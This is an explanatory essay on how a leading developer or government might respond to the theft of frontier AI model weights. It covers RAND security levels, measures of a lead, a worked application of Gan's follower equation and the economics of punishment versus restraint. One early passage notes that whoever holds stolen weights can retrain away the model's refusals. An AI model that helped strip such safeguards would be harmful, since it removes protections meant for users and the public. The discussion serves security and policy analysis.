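# Responding to the theft of a frontier AI model with restraint and a race to regain the lead

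## What is taken in a model theft, and how a victim can respond

The theft of a frontier AI model is the unauthorised copying of the numbers that encode what the model can do. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies train such models, and both they and their governments care a good deal about who is ahead. The leader is the developer or country that loses exclusive control of its model, and the follower is the one that was behind and obtains the copy. A theft narrows the gap between them. The leader can try to punish the thief, or it can instead work on building the next model sooner, guarding it better, or both. Restraint means choosing not to punish the thief, whatever else the leader does.

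### Model weights

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, has an architecture, which is the design of the network, and weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model costs under half a cent for about 750 words. These figures are for 2023 models, and training runs have grown since. Weights are worth stealing because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The thief still needs computing power and the architecture, which an attacker might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

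A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but it can do neither with a copy that someone else runs. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model, so although the copy keeps the refusals that the company trained into it, the new holder can remove them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called such safeguards "effectively meaningless". He was speaking of models whose developers publish the weights, but a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy in the same way.

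"Theft" is a slightly misleading word, because the owner still has the weights and can go on running, selling and improving the model. The owner can't recover the stolen copy, since the thief can duplicate the file at will and handing over one copy proves nothing about the others. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Those were leaks rather than secret break-ins by a rival state, so they are precedents only for the irreversibility. Because a theft can't be undone, a response can only punish the thief, discourage the next attempt, or change how the two sides develop AI from then on.

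### Stolen methods and copied outputs

In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) listed three separate things that China might want to steal: the weights, the algorithms or tacit knowledge behind training, and the chips.

Stolen research methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards but, unlike stolen weights, they don't provide a working model immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's preferences between answers to steer a model's behaviour. A spy who had obtained it before its publication would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models, provided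 they had the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Methods are also harder to secure. A file of weights runs to terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, whereas methods are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The 20 experts at the workshop behind the report thought that some of the most important methods could leak in an overheard phone call. This is their judgement rather than a count of actual thefts, but it is probably not far wrong, since a training trick can be described briefly. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because a thief who has the weights can learn from them some of the methods used to make the model.

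Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks drew the same distinction in a letter to AI companies, writing that stolen weights are less like a blueprint and more like a finished product. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published the letter in April. Their comparison is right about the first few months, but the blueprint may be more valuable over a longer period. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model.

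Distillation means prompting one model for outputs and using them to train another, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. It involves neither the weights nor a break-in. The copier is a customer, often one with a false identity, and gains part of the model's ability. Political debate tends to conflate distillation with theft of the weights. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill of April 2026, targets "query-and-copy techniques", meaning distillation, which was the subject of a dispute between American laboratories and Chinese firms that year. Readers who see "model theft" in a news report should check which of the two its author means.

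### The five security levels

Some attackers can steal the weights more easily than others. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and used their views to build a scale of five security levels. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker and includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that the system can likely stop | One of its requirements |
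|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights on servers only, not on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Limits, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave |
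| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's wording is weaker for SL5 than for the other levels. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations, and in 2024 its researchers thought that no company could yet reach that level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The bottom two rows of the table are therefore much less settled than the top two. The scale has still become the common vocabulary, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 standard for the highest level, takes its terms from it.

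Laboratories may fall well short of the standards in this scale. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A laboratory that allowed this would miss one of the requirements for SL2. The speaker made the remark in passing and named no company, so it is only grounds for suspicion.

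### Two decisions after a detected theft

A victim can respond to a theft only after noticing it, which may take a long time. RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Until it discovers the theft, the victim carries on as before without having chosen to.

Once the leader learns of the theft, it must decide whether to punish the thief and what to do about its own development. It can accelerate, harden (raise security so that the next model and the research behind it are harder to steal), carry on, or slow down. The two decisions are separate, so the leader can, at least in principle, choose any combination in the following table.

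| The leader's own development | With punishment | With restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Sanctions on the thief, and an earlier start for the next training run | No penalty, and an earlier start for the next training run |
| Harden | Prosecutions, and stricter protection of the next model | No penalty, and stricter protection of the next model |
| Carry on | Sanctions, with development plans unchanged | Acceptance of the loss |
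| Slow down | Sanctions during a pause for repairs or safety work | A pause without penalties, perhaps with an offer of talks |

A leader can also combine two responses from the table. The obvious pair is accelerating and hardening security, although strict security tends to slow researchers down. Acceleration becomes racing when the developer aims to be ahead of a rival and gives up something else for speed.

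A government usually makes the first of the victim's two decisions, and a company makes the second. Governments hold most of the tools of punishment. Proposals for punishing distillation, described by The Straits Times in April 2026, included sanctions under emergency economic powers, a place on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist and referral to the Justice Department for prosecution. Nothing about these tools limits them to distillation, and a government willing to use them against a customer who broke the rules would presumably consider using them against a thief.

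A company has far fewer options. It can close accounts, refuse to do business, sue, and take its evidence to the authorities. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, gives it no general right to break into the thief's computers in return. A lawsuit is of little use against a foreign intelligence service. Even the modest remedy for distillation may not apply, because American laboratories treated distillation as a breach of their terms of service, as Toner explained, and someone who breaks in and copies the weights may never have agreed to any terms. The law therefore largely requires a company acting alone to show restraint, and its main choice is how to proceed with its own development.

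This division of labour means that the government has to hear about the theft, and the company is likely to know first. Grassley and Banks evidently did not assume that a company would report it. Their letter to nine companies, as described in Taiwan's Liberty Times (盧, 2026, *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*), asked, among other things, whether each company had a procedure for telling the American government about a stolen model and whether it was confident of keeping its weights from attackers backed by the Chinese state.

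Governments do combine these options. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, strengthening defences and punishing those who extract capabilities illicitly. The report is again a response to copying that falls short of weight theft.

### Three measures of a lead

Saying that a leader wants to regain its lead requires defining "lead", because the word is used for three quantities that can differ for the same pair of rivals.

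- The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capability at one moment, on a stated scale.
- The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

Suppose the leader scores 150 on some index of capability and the follower scores 140, so the capability gap is 10 points. If the leader has been gaining 1.25 points a month, it passed 140 eight months ago, and the calendar lag is 8 months. If the follower gains 1 point a month, it needs 10 months to reach 150, which is the catch-up time. The calendar lag depends on the leader's past speed, while the catch-up time depends on the follower's future speed. A follower with fewer chips may need longer than the leader did. A follower may need less time if it benefits from diffusion,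 which is progress drawn from the leader's knowledge through publication, hiring, copying or spying.

If the follower steals the leader's best model, all three measures drop to zero on paper, though there are limits to what a thief can do with a copy. If the follower instead steals a model that the leader finished two months earlier, at 147.5 points, the gap is 2.5 points, the calendar lag is 2 months and the catch-up time is 2.5 months.

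After the theft, the gap depends on the difference between the two sides' speeds. If the theft closed the gap completely and both sides continue at their old pace, the leader pulls away by a quarter of a point a month and needs 40 months to rebuild its 10-point lead. If it doubled its pace, it would need less than seven months, which is why racing is tempting. But a second successful theft would return the gap to zero, however much the leader had spent on speed, and this is the basic case for hardening. These numbers are invented, and real progress is less steady. In particular, the follower may well speed up once it has the stolen model.

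### The public record up to late 2026

At the end of September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper describes the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report. Khanna asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a Chinese theft of advanced weights could wipe out the American lead in a single click. In the terms of the example above, he was assuming that the measures fall to zero, which is a strong assumption.

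Alper also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had described many cases of distillation by Chinese firms, while few cases of stolen weights were known. Alper does not identify any of those few. By November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading laboratory's frontier weights.

Some incidents come close to the theft of a frontier model. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first incident, which the company reported in early October, the intruders used its internal credentials and reached some customers' confidential data, datasets and partly built models. The second, on October 24, went through an outside cloud provider and exposed tens of thousands of files. Fireworks AI is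 a host, not a leading laboratory, and partly built models are not frontier weights, but the break-ins show that attackers can reach models through a supplier. In another case, a former Google engineer was convicted in 2026 of stealing AI secrets, and 盧 notes that Grassley and Banks cited the conviction in their letter.

The absence of a confirmed case should give little comfort. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Restraint may further reduce the number of publicly known cases, since a government that has decided not to punish a theft has little reason to announce it. Claims about how a leader would or should behave after losing its weights therefore rest on formal models, scenarios, one behavioural experiment and cases that only partly resemble weight theft.

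## How much of a lead a theft removes

A stolen model reflects what the leader could do on the day it was copied. The thief doesn't also gain the leader's rate of progress, which depends on chips, staff, data and research methods that mostly stay with the leader. The two developers could therefore have the same model on the day of the theft and be far apart in capability a year later.

A theft can't remove more of a lead than existed, and estimates of the American lead differ. Lohn testified in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, from June, reported that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, and that Stanford's AI Index Report suggested Chinese models had largely erased it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought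 it quite possible that China had very good models it hadn't shown anyone. If he is right, a Chinese thief would gain less than the published comparisons imply. Six months is a reasonable working figure for the calendar lag, but a follower short of chips could take longer than that to catch up, in which case a theft would save it more time.

### Chips to run and retrain the copy

A thief needs chips to run the copy, and more chips to improve it. The most detailed public figures on China's chip supply come from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and potential investors. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript. Bloomberg had not verified it either when Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of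 funding pause after viral posts* that the company had suspended a later round of fundraising. Liang also had a reason to dwell on the chip shortage, because he was raising money for a company that wanted more computing capacity.

Liang said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8%, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, enough for fewer than four such projects, and Liang thought that the shortage would last at least three years. The 200,000 chips were for a very large model, with about 800 billion weights active at a time, according to a Spanish account of the transcript, OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. Liang estimated that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would do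 the same job, and DeepSeek already had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from an earlier Nvidia generation. He didn't explain how he arrived at four Huawei chips to one from Nvidia, and the ratio may well differ between training and running a model.

A shortage like this makes a theft more attractive, because the thief gets a model it lacks the chips to train. It also makes the theft less useful, because the thief still has too few chips to run the copy on a large scale or to train a successor. Transformer reports that OpenAI intended to run an automated research "intern" on around eight times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency) as DeepSeek had in total. If DeepSeek stole the intern and ran it on every chip in the company, the intern could do roughly an eighth of the work OpenAI planned for it.

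Improving a finished model usually takes less computing power than training one from scratch, so the shortage probably limits retraining less. DeepSeek has also done a lot with few chips. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, although OKdiario points out that the well-known cost figure for that run leaves out earlier research and experiments.

The supply of chips is not fixed either. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, believed that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that it had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Renting chips abroad would be riskier for a thief than for an ordinary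 customer, because the thief would have to put the stolen weights on somebody else's computers.

### Staff, methods and data

A thief also needs people who can make the copy work. Lohn contrasts stolen blueprints with the knowledge needed to turn them into a working system. His example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips. It is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience. Using stolen weights takes less of this expertise, and a leading Chinese laboratory would probably have enough of the right people. Liang said that talent was not the bottleneck, and Toner warned senators against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft alone, because Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative. The need for skilled staff matters more for a criminal group, or for a state that has never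 trained a large model.

Stolen weights raise the thief's capability, and if it also takes the methods behind them, it can make further progress faster. With enough chips, it can then improve the copy much as the leader would have. Intruders have already stolen methods at least once. Toner cites an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and extracted information about how the company develops its technology. Methods may also become easier to steal. Lohn argues that companies are writing down more of the institutional knowledge that used to be in engineers' heads, so that AI agents can use it.

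Data is a less obvious constraint. According to translated extracts from the transcript published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He attributed the gap with American companies mainly to high-quality labelling, which he said was limited by time, not money. A stolen model could ease this constraint. Distillation already provides training data, and Anthropic counted over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be distillation attempts by three Chinese firms. Someone who holds the weights needs no accounts and can generate as much text as their chips allow. Stealing the weights alone could therefore speed up the thief's progress somewhat.

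The largest gain in speed would come from a model that does AI research. Liang told the investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help DeepSeek build the one after it. He added that AI was already very useful for this, but so far only when working with people. A thief that steals such a model gets research help that improves with every later theft, and would get far more from a model that could do research without supervision. But these models also need chips to run, so the thief's gain would still depend on its chip supply.

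### How fast a stolen model ages

A stolen model falls behind as better models are developed, unless the thief improves it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If this continued, a copy of the best model, stolen on the day it was finished and never improved, would be about 7 points behind after six months.

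Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the most capable open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, a stolen copy that the thief didn't improve would fall 8 points behind in about seven months. By then, the thief might have been able to download an equally good model for free.

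Epoch also measured the lag in time and got a shorter figure, an average of four months. The two results look inconsistent, since the frontier should rise by fewer than 5 points in four months. The likely explanation is that the best score rises in jumps, so that a model can be several points below today's leader and only a few months behind the date at which an earlier leader passed it. The list of findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows how much the lag also depends on the test:

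| Date of the finding | What Epoch measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The bottom two rows come from narrower tests, so the table doesn't show that the lag is growing. In a second estimate for cyber capabilities, the British government's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A stolen frontier model would therefore give its holder cyber capabilities roughly four to seven months before the public could download a comparable model.

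That is long enough for some purposes. A state that wants to use the model to break into computers can start at once, and Lohn points out that the leading models were beginning to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. The stolen copy's ageing matters much more to a thief that wants to compete in AI development, because the thief has to keep improving the copy to stay level with a leader working on the next model.

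### Gan's follower equation

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a simple model for quantifying this competition. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, devised it to study agreements to pause AI development. The model leaves out theft, but it includes a leader, a follower and the follower's ability to learn from the leader, which are most of what is needed to estimate how much of a lead a theft removes.

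Capability in this model runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates the engineering work of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and would need 18 months at full speed to reach 1. The scale therefore describes a future stage of AI development and has no fixed relation to Epoch's points. With F for the leader's capability and B for the follower's, the follower's rate of progress is

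dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − B, 0)

The terms before the plus sign represent the follower's own research. The constant a is the follower's initial research speed, measured at capability 0. The factor e^(γt) represents growth in its computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that doubling the pace of research takes four times as much computing power, so this factor doubles every year. The ratio φ(B)/φ(0) represents how much AI helps with AI research. It rises tenfold between capability 0 and capability 1 because better models help more.

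The term after the plus sign is diffusion. Each month the follower gains a fixed fraction, δ, of the capability gap, F − B, so its gains shrink as it catches up and has less left to learn from the leader. If the follower is ahead, the maximum is zero and it gains nothing this way.

Gan set the constants to match two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. Both figures are judgements, not measurements. Together with Gan's other assumptions, they give a starting gap of 0.0585, a = 0.0016 and δ = 0.106, which means the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

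At the start, the follower gains about 0.0014 a month from its own research and 0.0062 from diffusion, so diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress. Diffusion fades as the follower approaches the leader, and the follower has to cover the last stretch almost entirely by its own slow research. Catching a halted leader therefore takes 12 months, even though the lag is only six months.

The 81% follows from the two targets and is sensitive to them. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, Gan keeps the 12-month catch-up time and varies the lag. Diffusion then accounts for 94% of the follower's progress with a lag of four months, 80% with six and 58% with eight. Nobody has measured this share for any real pair of rivals.

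### The gap after a theft

The following calculation applies Gan's equation to a theft and isn't one of Gan's results. If the follower steals the leader's best model at the start and can use it fully at once, the gap of 0.0585 drops to zero. If both sides then keep their starting research speeds, each month the leader gains 0.01235, and the follower gains 0.0016 from its own research plus 10.6% of the current gap.

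Immediately after the theft there is no gap, so there is no diffusion. The follower's progress falls from 0.0076 a month to 0.0016, since it has nothing left to learn from the leader. The leader pulls away, diffusion returns as the gap widens, and the gap grows more and more slowly towards the level at which the two sides move at the same speed. That level is the difference between their research speeds divided by the diffusion rate:

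(0.01235 − 0.0016) / 0.106 = 0.101

Gan's formula for the gap at constant speeds then reduces to

gap after t months = 0.101 × (1 − e^(−0.106t))

This gives a gap of 0.010 after one month, 0.028 after three and 0.048 after six. The gap returns to 0.0585 after about 8.1 months, without the leader accelerating, hardening its security or punishing anybody. Without diffusion, this would take only 5.5 months. Diffusion therefore adds more than two and a half months, a delay that better security could reduce.

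The time needed to regain the lead depends on whether the lead is measured in capability or calendar time. When the capability gap has returned to its old size, the calendar lag is only 4.7 months, because the leader now makes the same progress faster than before the theft. Restoring a six-month calendar lag takes about 12.5 months at these speeds.

All of these figures depend on the illustrative inputs, and holding the speeds constant is unrealistic. The next table changes one assumption of the example at a time. The results again come from applying Gan's equation and are not Gan's own.

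| Change to the example | Time until the old capability gap reopens |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months |
| The theft closes only half of the gap | 4.9 months |
| Both sides' computing power grows | 6.1 months |
| Computing power grows, and better models speed up research | 5.3 months |
| The follower's own research runs twice as fast | 10.8 months |
| The follower has an eighth of the leader's computing power | 14.2 months |
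| The follower kept pace before the theft without any diffusion | 16.2 months |

Growth in computing power shortens the wait because it multiplies each side's research speed, and the leader's is much higher. Help from better models shortens it for the same reason. A leader that also deliberately sped up its research would shorten the wait further. The row in which the theft closes half of the gap is perhaps the most realistic, since a thief may steal an older model or take months to start using a new one.

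The leader would wait longer to regain its lead if the copy made the thief's own researchers faster. The example already includes a small speedup. In Gan's equation, moving from the follower's old level to the leader's raises the follower's research speed by about 14%, because a better model gives researchers more help. If the copy doubled the follower's research speed, the wait would grow to nearly 11 months. If it made that research about 3.8 times as fast, the gap would settle at or below its old size, and the leader would never quite regain its lead without doing something more.

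A late theft is also worth more than an early one. Gan's leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and about three to cover the second, so a six-month lag means a much larger gap in capability near the end. If a follower six months behind stole the leader's model in month 15, it would roughly double its research productivity immediately.

The least certain input is probably the strength of the follower's own research. The calibration sets it equal to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. The leaked remarks don't establish whether this is realistic. If OpenAI's research intern alone takes eight times DeepSeek's total computing power, DeepSeek has less than an eighth of OpenAI's. That makes 1.7% possible, but also a figure several times higher, and at a full eighth the wait is already 14 months. The row without diffusion is the extreme case, in which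 the follower never relied on the leader's knowledge. It loses nothing when diffusion stops, so the leader has to outpace a strong rival.

Using a single number for capability also causes a problem. Gan's follower stops learning from the leader once their capabilities are equal. A real thief of weights would have the leader's model without necessarily understanding how the leader made it, and could go on learning methods from publications, new employees and the copy itself. The example may therefore slow the follower too much after the theft, in which case 8.1 months is too short.

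Repeated theft would do more damage than any of these changes. If the follower stole the leader's newest model every six months, the gap would return to zero each time. At the starting speeds, it would never exceed about four fifths of its old size, and it would average less than half its old size.

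## When leaving a theft unpunished is rational

Punishing a theft can't undo it, so a government that has just lost a model to a spy should ask what punishment would change from then on. It may make another theft less likely, and it may make the copy less useful to the thief. It also has costs. The thief may hit back, the accusation may reveal how the government learned of the theft, and the two governments may lose other bargains they hoped to strike. Punishment pays only if

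(p₀ − p₁) × L + D > C

Here p₀ is the chance of another theft if the victim shows restraint, and p₁ is the chance if it punishes. L is the loss from another theft, D is the damage that punishment does to the thief's use of the copy, and C is the victim's own loss from punishing. The loss from the theft that has already happened doesn't appear, because the victim bears it either way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another theft would do the victim 100 units of harm, and that punishment would cut the chance of one from 0.60 to 0.45. Punishment would then reduce the expected harm by 0.15 × 100 = 15 units. If it also hindered the thief's use of the copy, and that was worth 5 units to the victim, the total benefit would be 20. If punishing the thief did the victim 30 units of harm, the victim would do better to leave the theft unpunished, even though punishment would make another theft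 less likely.

Punishment would break even only if it cut the chance of another theft to 0.35, or if another theft would cost the victim about 167. A loss that large is plausible. A late theft is worth more than an early one, so a victim that is right to show restraint this year might be right to punish the same act two years later.

### How hardening changes the comparison

For another theft to happen, the thief must try again and succeed. The example's 0.60 chance of another theft could come from a 0.80 chance of an attempt and a 0.75 chance that the attempt succeeds. Punishment makes the thief less willing to try, which lowers the chance of an attempt from 0.80 to 0.60. Hardening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If hardening halves that chance, the comparison changes as follows.

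| Case | Chance of another theft with restraint | Chance with punishment | Gain from punishing | Cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 0.60 | 0.45 | 20 | 30 |
| Hardening | 0.30 | 0.225 | 12.5 | 30 |
| Hardening, and the penalty stops all attempts | 0.30 | 0 | 35 | 30 |

Hardening security alone cuts the chance of another theft from 0.60 to 0.30. Before subtracting the costs of hardening, that reduction is worth 30, twice the deterrent value of punishing. Hardening also leaves fewer thefts for punishment to prevent, so the gain from punishing falls from 20 to 12.5.

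This result assumes that punishment deters the same share of attempts however well the victim guards its models, which may be wrong. A thief that weighs risks against gains might keep trying despite a penalty when three attempts in four succeed, but give up when most of them fail. The bottom row shows that case, where punishment is worthwhile. Hardening therefore weakens the case for punishing a thief that will keep trying regardless, but can strengthen it for one that was already close to giving up. A state that treats frontier weights as a top intelligence priority would probably keep trying.

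### Doubt about the culprit

So far we have assumed that the victim knows who stole the model. Suppose the victim loses only 12 by punishing and gains 20 if it punishes the right culprit, which would leave it 8 better off. If it is only 70% sure who the culprit is, and a false accusation would lose it another 10, the expected result is 0.7 × 20 − 12 − 0.3 × 10 = −1. With these numbers, the victim should punish only if it is more than about 73% sure.

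In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modelled several possible attackers and a defender that sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked. In their model, the defender can weaken deterrence by demanding too much certainty before retaliating, or by detecting more attacks that it can't trace. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, and the others can attack more freely. China is the usual suspect in thefts from the United States, so another thief might hope that Washington would blame Beijing.

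Even when the victim can trace copying to a company, it may not know how far a government is responsible. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a warning about distillation campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. Knowing about the campaigns is far from ordering them, and a penalty on the state would need a stronger finding than a penalty on the companies.

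It is also hard to tell how much the copying helped. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) argued that Chinese models trail American ones by a steady few months, a pattern that distillation would naturally produce and that independent innovation is very unlikely to explain. Mahmood was testifying for the America First Policy Institute, which wants Washington to do more against Chinese copying. The inference is weak because, in Gan's equation, any kind of diffusion pulls the gap towards a steady level, including through published papers and new employees. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

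A victim could settle some of these doubts by publishing its evidence, but it might lose the source. If the victim learned of the theft from an intercepted message or an agent in the thief's laboratory, that source is probably also its best way to find out what the thief is doing with the copy. The victim has less to lose when the evidence comes from a company's own records, as it may well when an employee copies files.

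### The victim's own spying

Most governments that spy also punish spies, but the other side can copy any penalty they introduce. When asked in September about reports that Iran had used Chinese satellite images to aim its strikes, President Trump replied that "we spy on them too", according to Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump’s meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn’t—achieved* (2026). He wasn't talking about AI, but a president who holds this view will find it awkward to treat the theft of a model as an outrage.

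American officials have usually answered this point by distinguishing espionage for national security from theft that benefits companies. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Frontier model weights are hard to classify this way, because the same model can be used to write marketing copy and to help break into a foreign ministry. A state that stole the weights could claim, with some justification, that it was collecting intelligence on a weapon.

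On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies over trade secrets that a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, had stolen. A week later, in what looks like a mirror image of that penalty, China's commerce ministry published draft rules against foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the draft would let the ministry stop a foreign company from investing in or trading with China and keep its staff out of the country. The ministry could act on an "actual threat" before any harm had occurred.

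The timing suggests retaliation, but Steptoe, a law firm, lists several Chinese measures to keep technology in the country that came before the sanctions. Chinese officials had widened the protection of trade secrets in June and proposed new export limits on 40 technologies on October 16. They might well have written the rules anyway. Either way, American companies would be exposed if China accused one of them of copying a Chinese model, and this risk grows as China develops more that is worth copying.

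### A copy that nobody can recall

Punishment can hinder the thief's use of the copy only by restricting something else the thief needs, most obviously computing power. On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced a rule on remote access to American chips in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" was the Trump administration's term for AI.

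National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the rule. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". American export rules measure chips in these units, and the threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer.

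Losing access to overseas computing could hurt a thief a good deal. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Doubling the time a thief needs to build on a stolen model would be worth far more than the 5 in the example.

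Yet the rule would be a poor deterrent to theft, because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anything. A penalty deters theft only if a company can avoid it by not stealing. A government that has already imposed its most painful restrictions for other reasons also has fewer left to threaten. The rule may even encourage the next theft by worsening China's chip shortage.

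Slow penalties affect the thief's use of the copy even less. Ding took Google's secrets in 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, a jury convicted him in January 2026, and the US sanctioned the five companies that October. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) adds that Ding got a year in prison and that the judge threw out the counts of economic espionage, a ruling that the Justice Department wants a higher court to reverse. Within about seven months, a stolen model that nobody improved would be no better than a free one, so penalties that arrive three years later can only influence the next thief.

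### A thief that expects retaliation

A state planning to steal a frontier model will expect some punishment and prepare for it. If it goes ahead anyway, it has presumably judged the expected penalty acceptable, and only a larger one is likely to change its mind. It may also have protected the targets the victim would attack. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China has isolated its data centres, and American sabotage after a theft fails against them.

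By 2026, China had prepared for economic penalties. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers depend on. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* calls the retaliation effective and says that Trump backed down. China was also becoming less vulnerable to chip controls. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. A new ban would therefore affect a smaller part of the market, though the projection doesn't show whether domestic chips can train a frontier model, and DeepSeek's founder doubted that they could.

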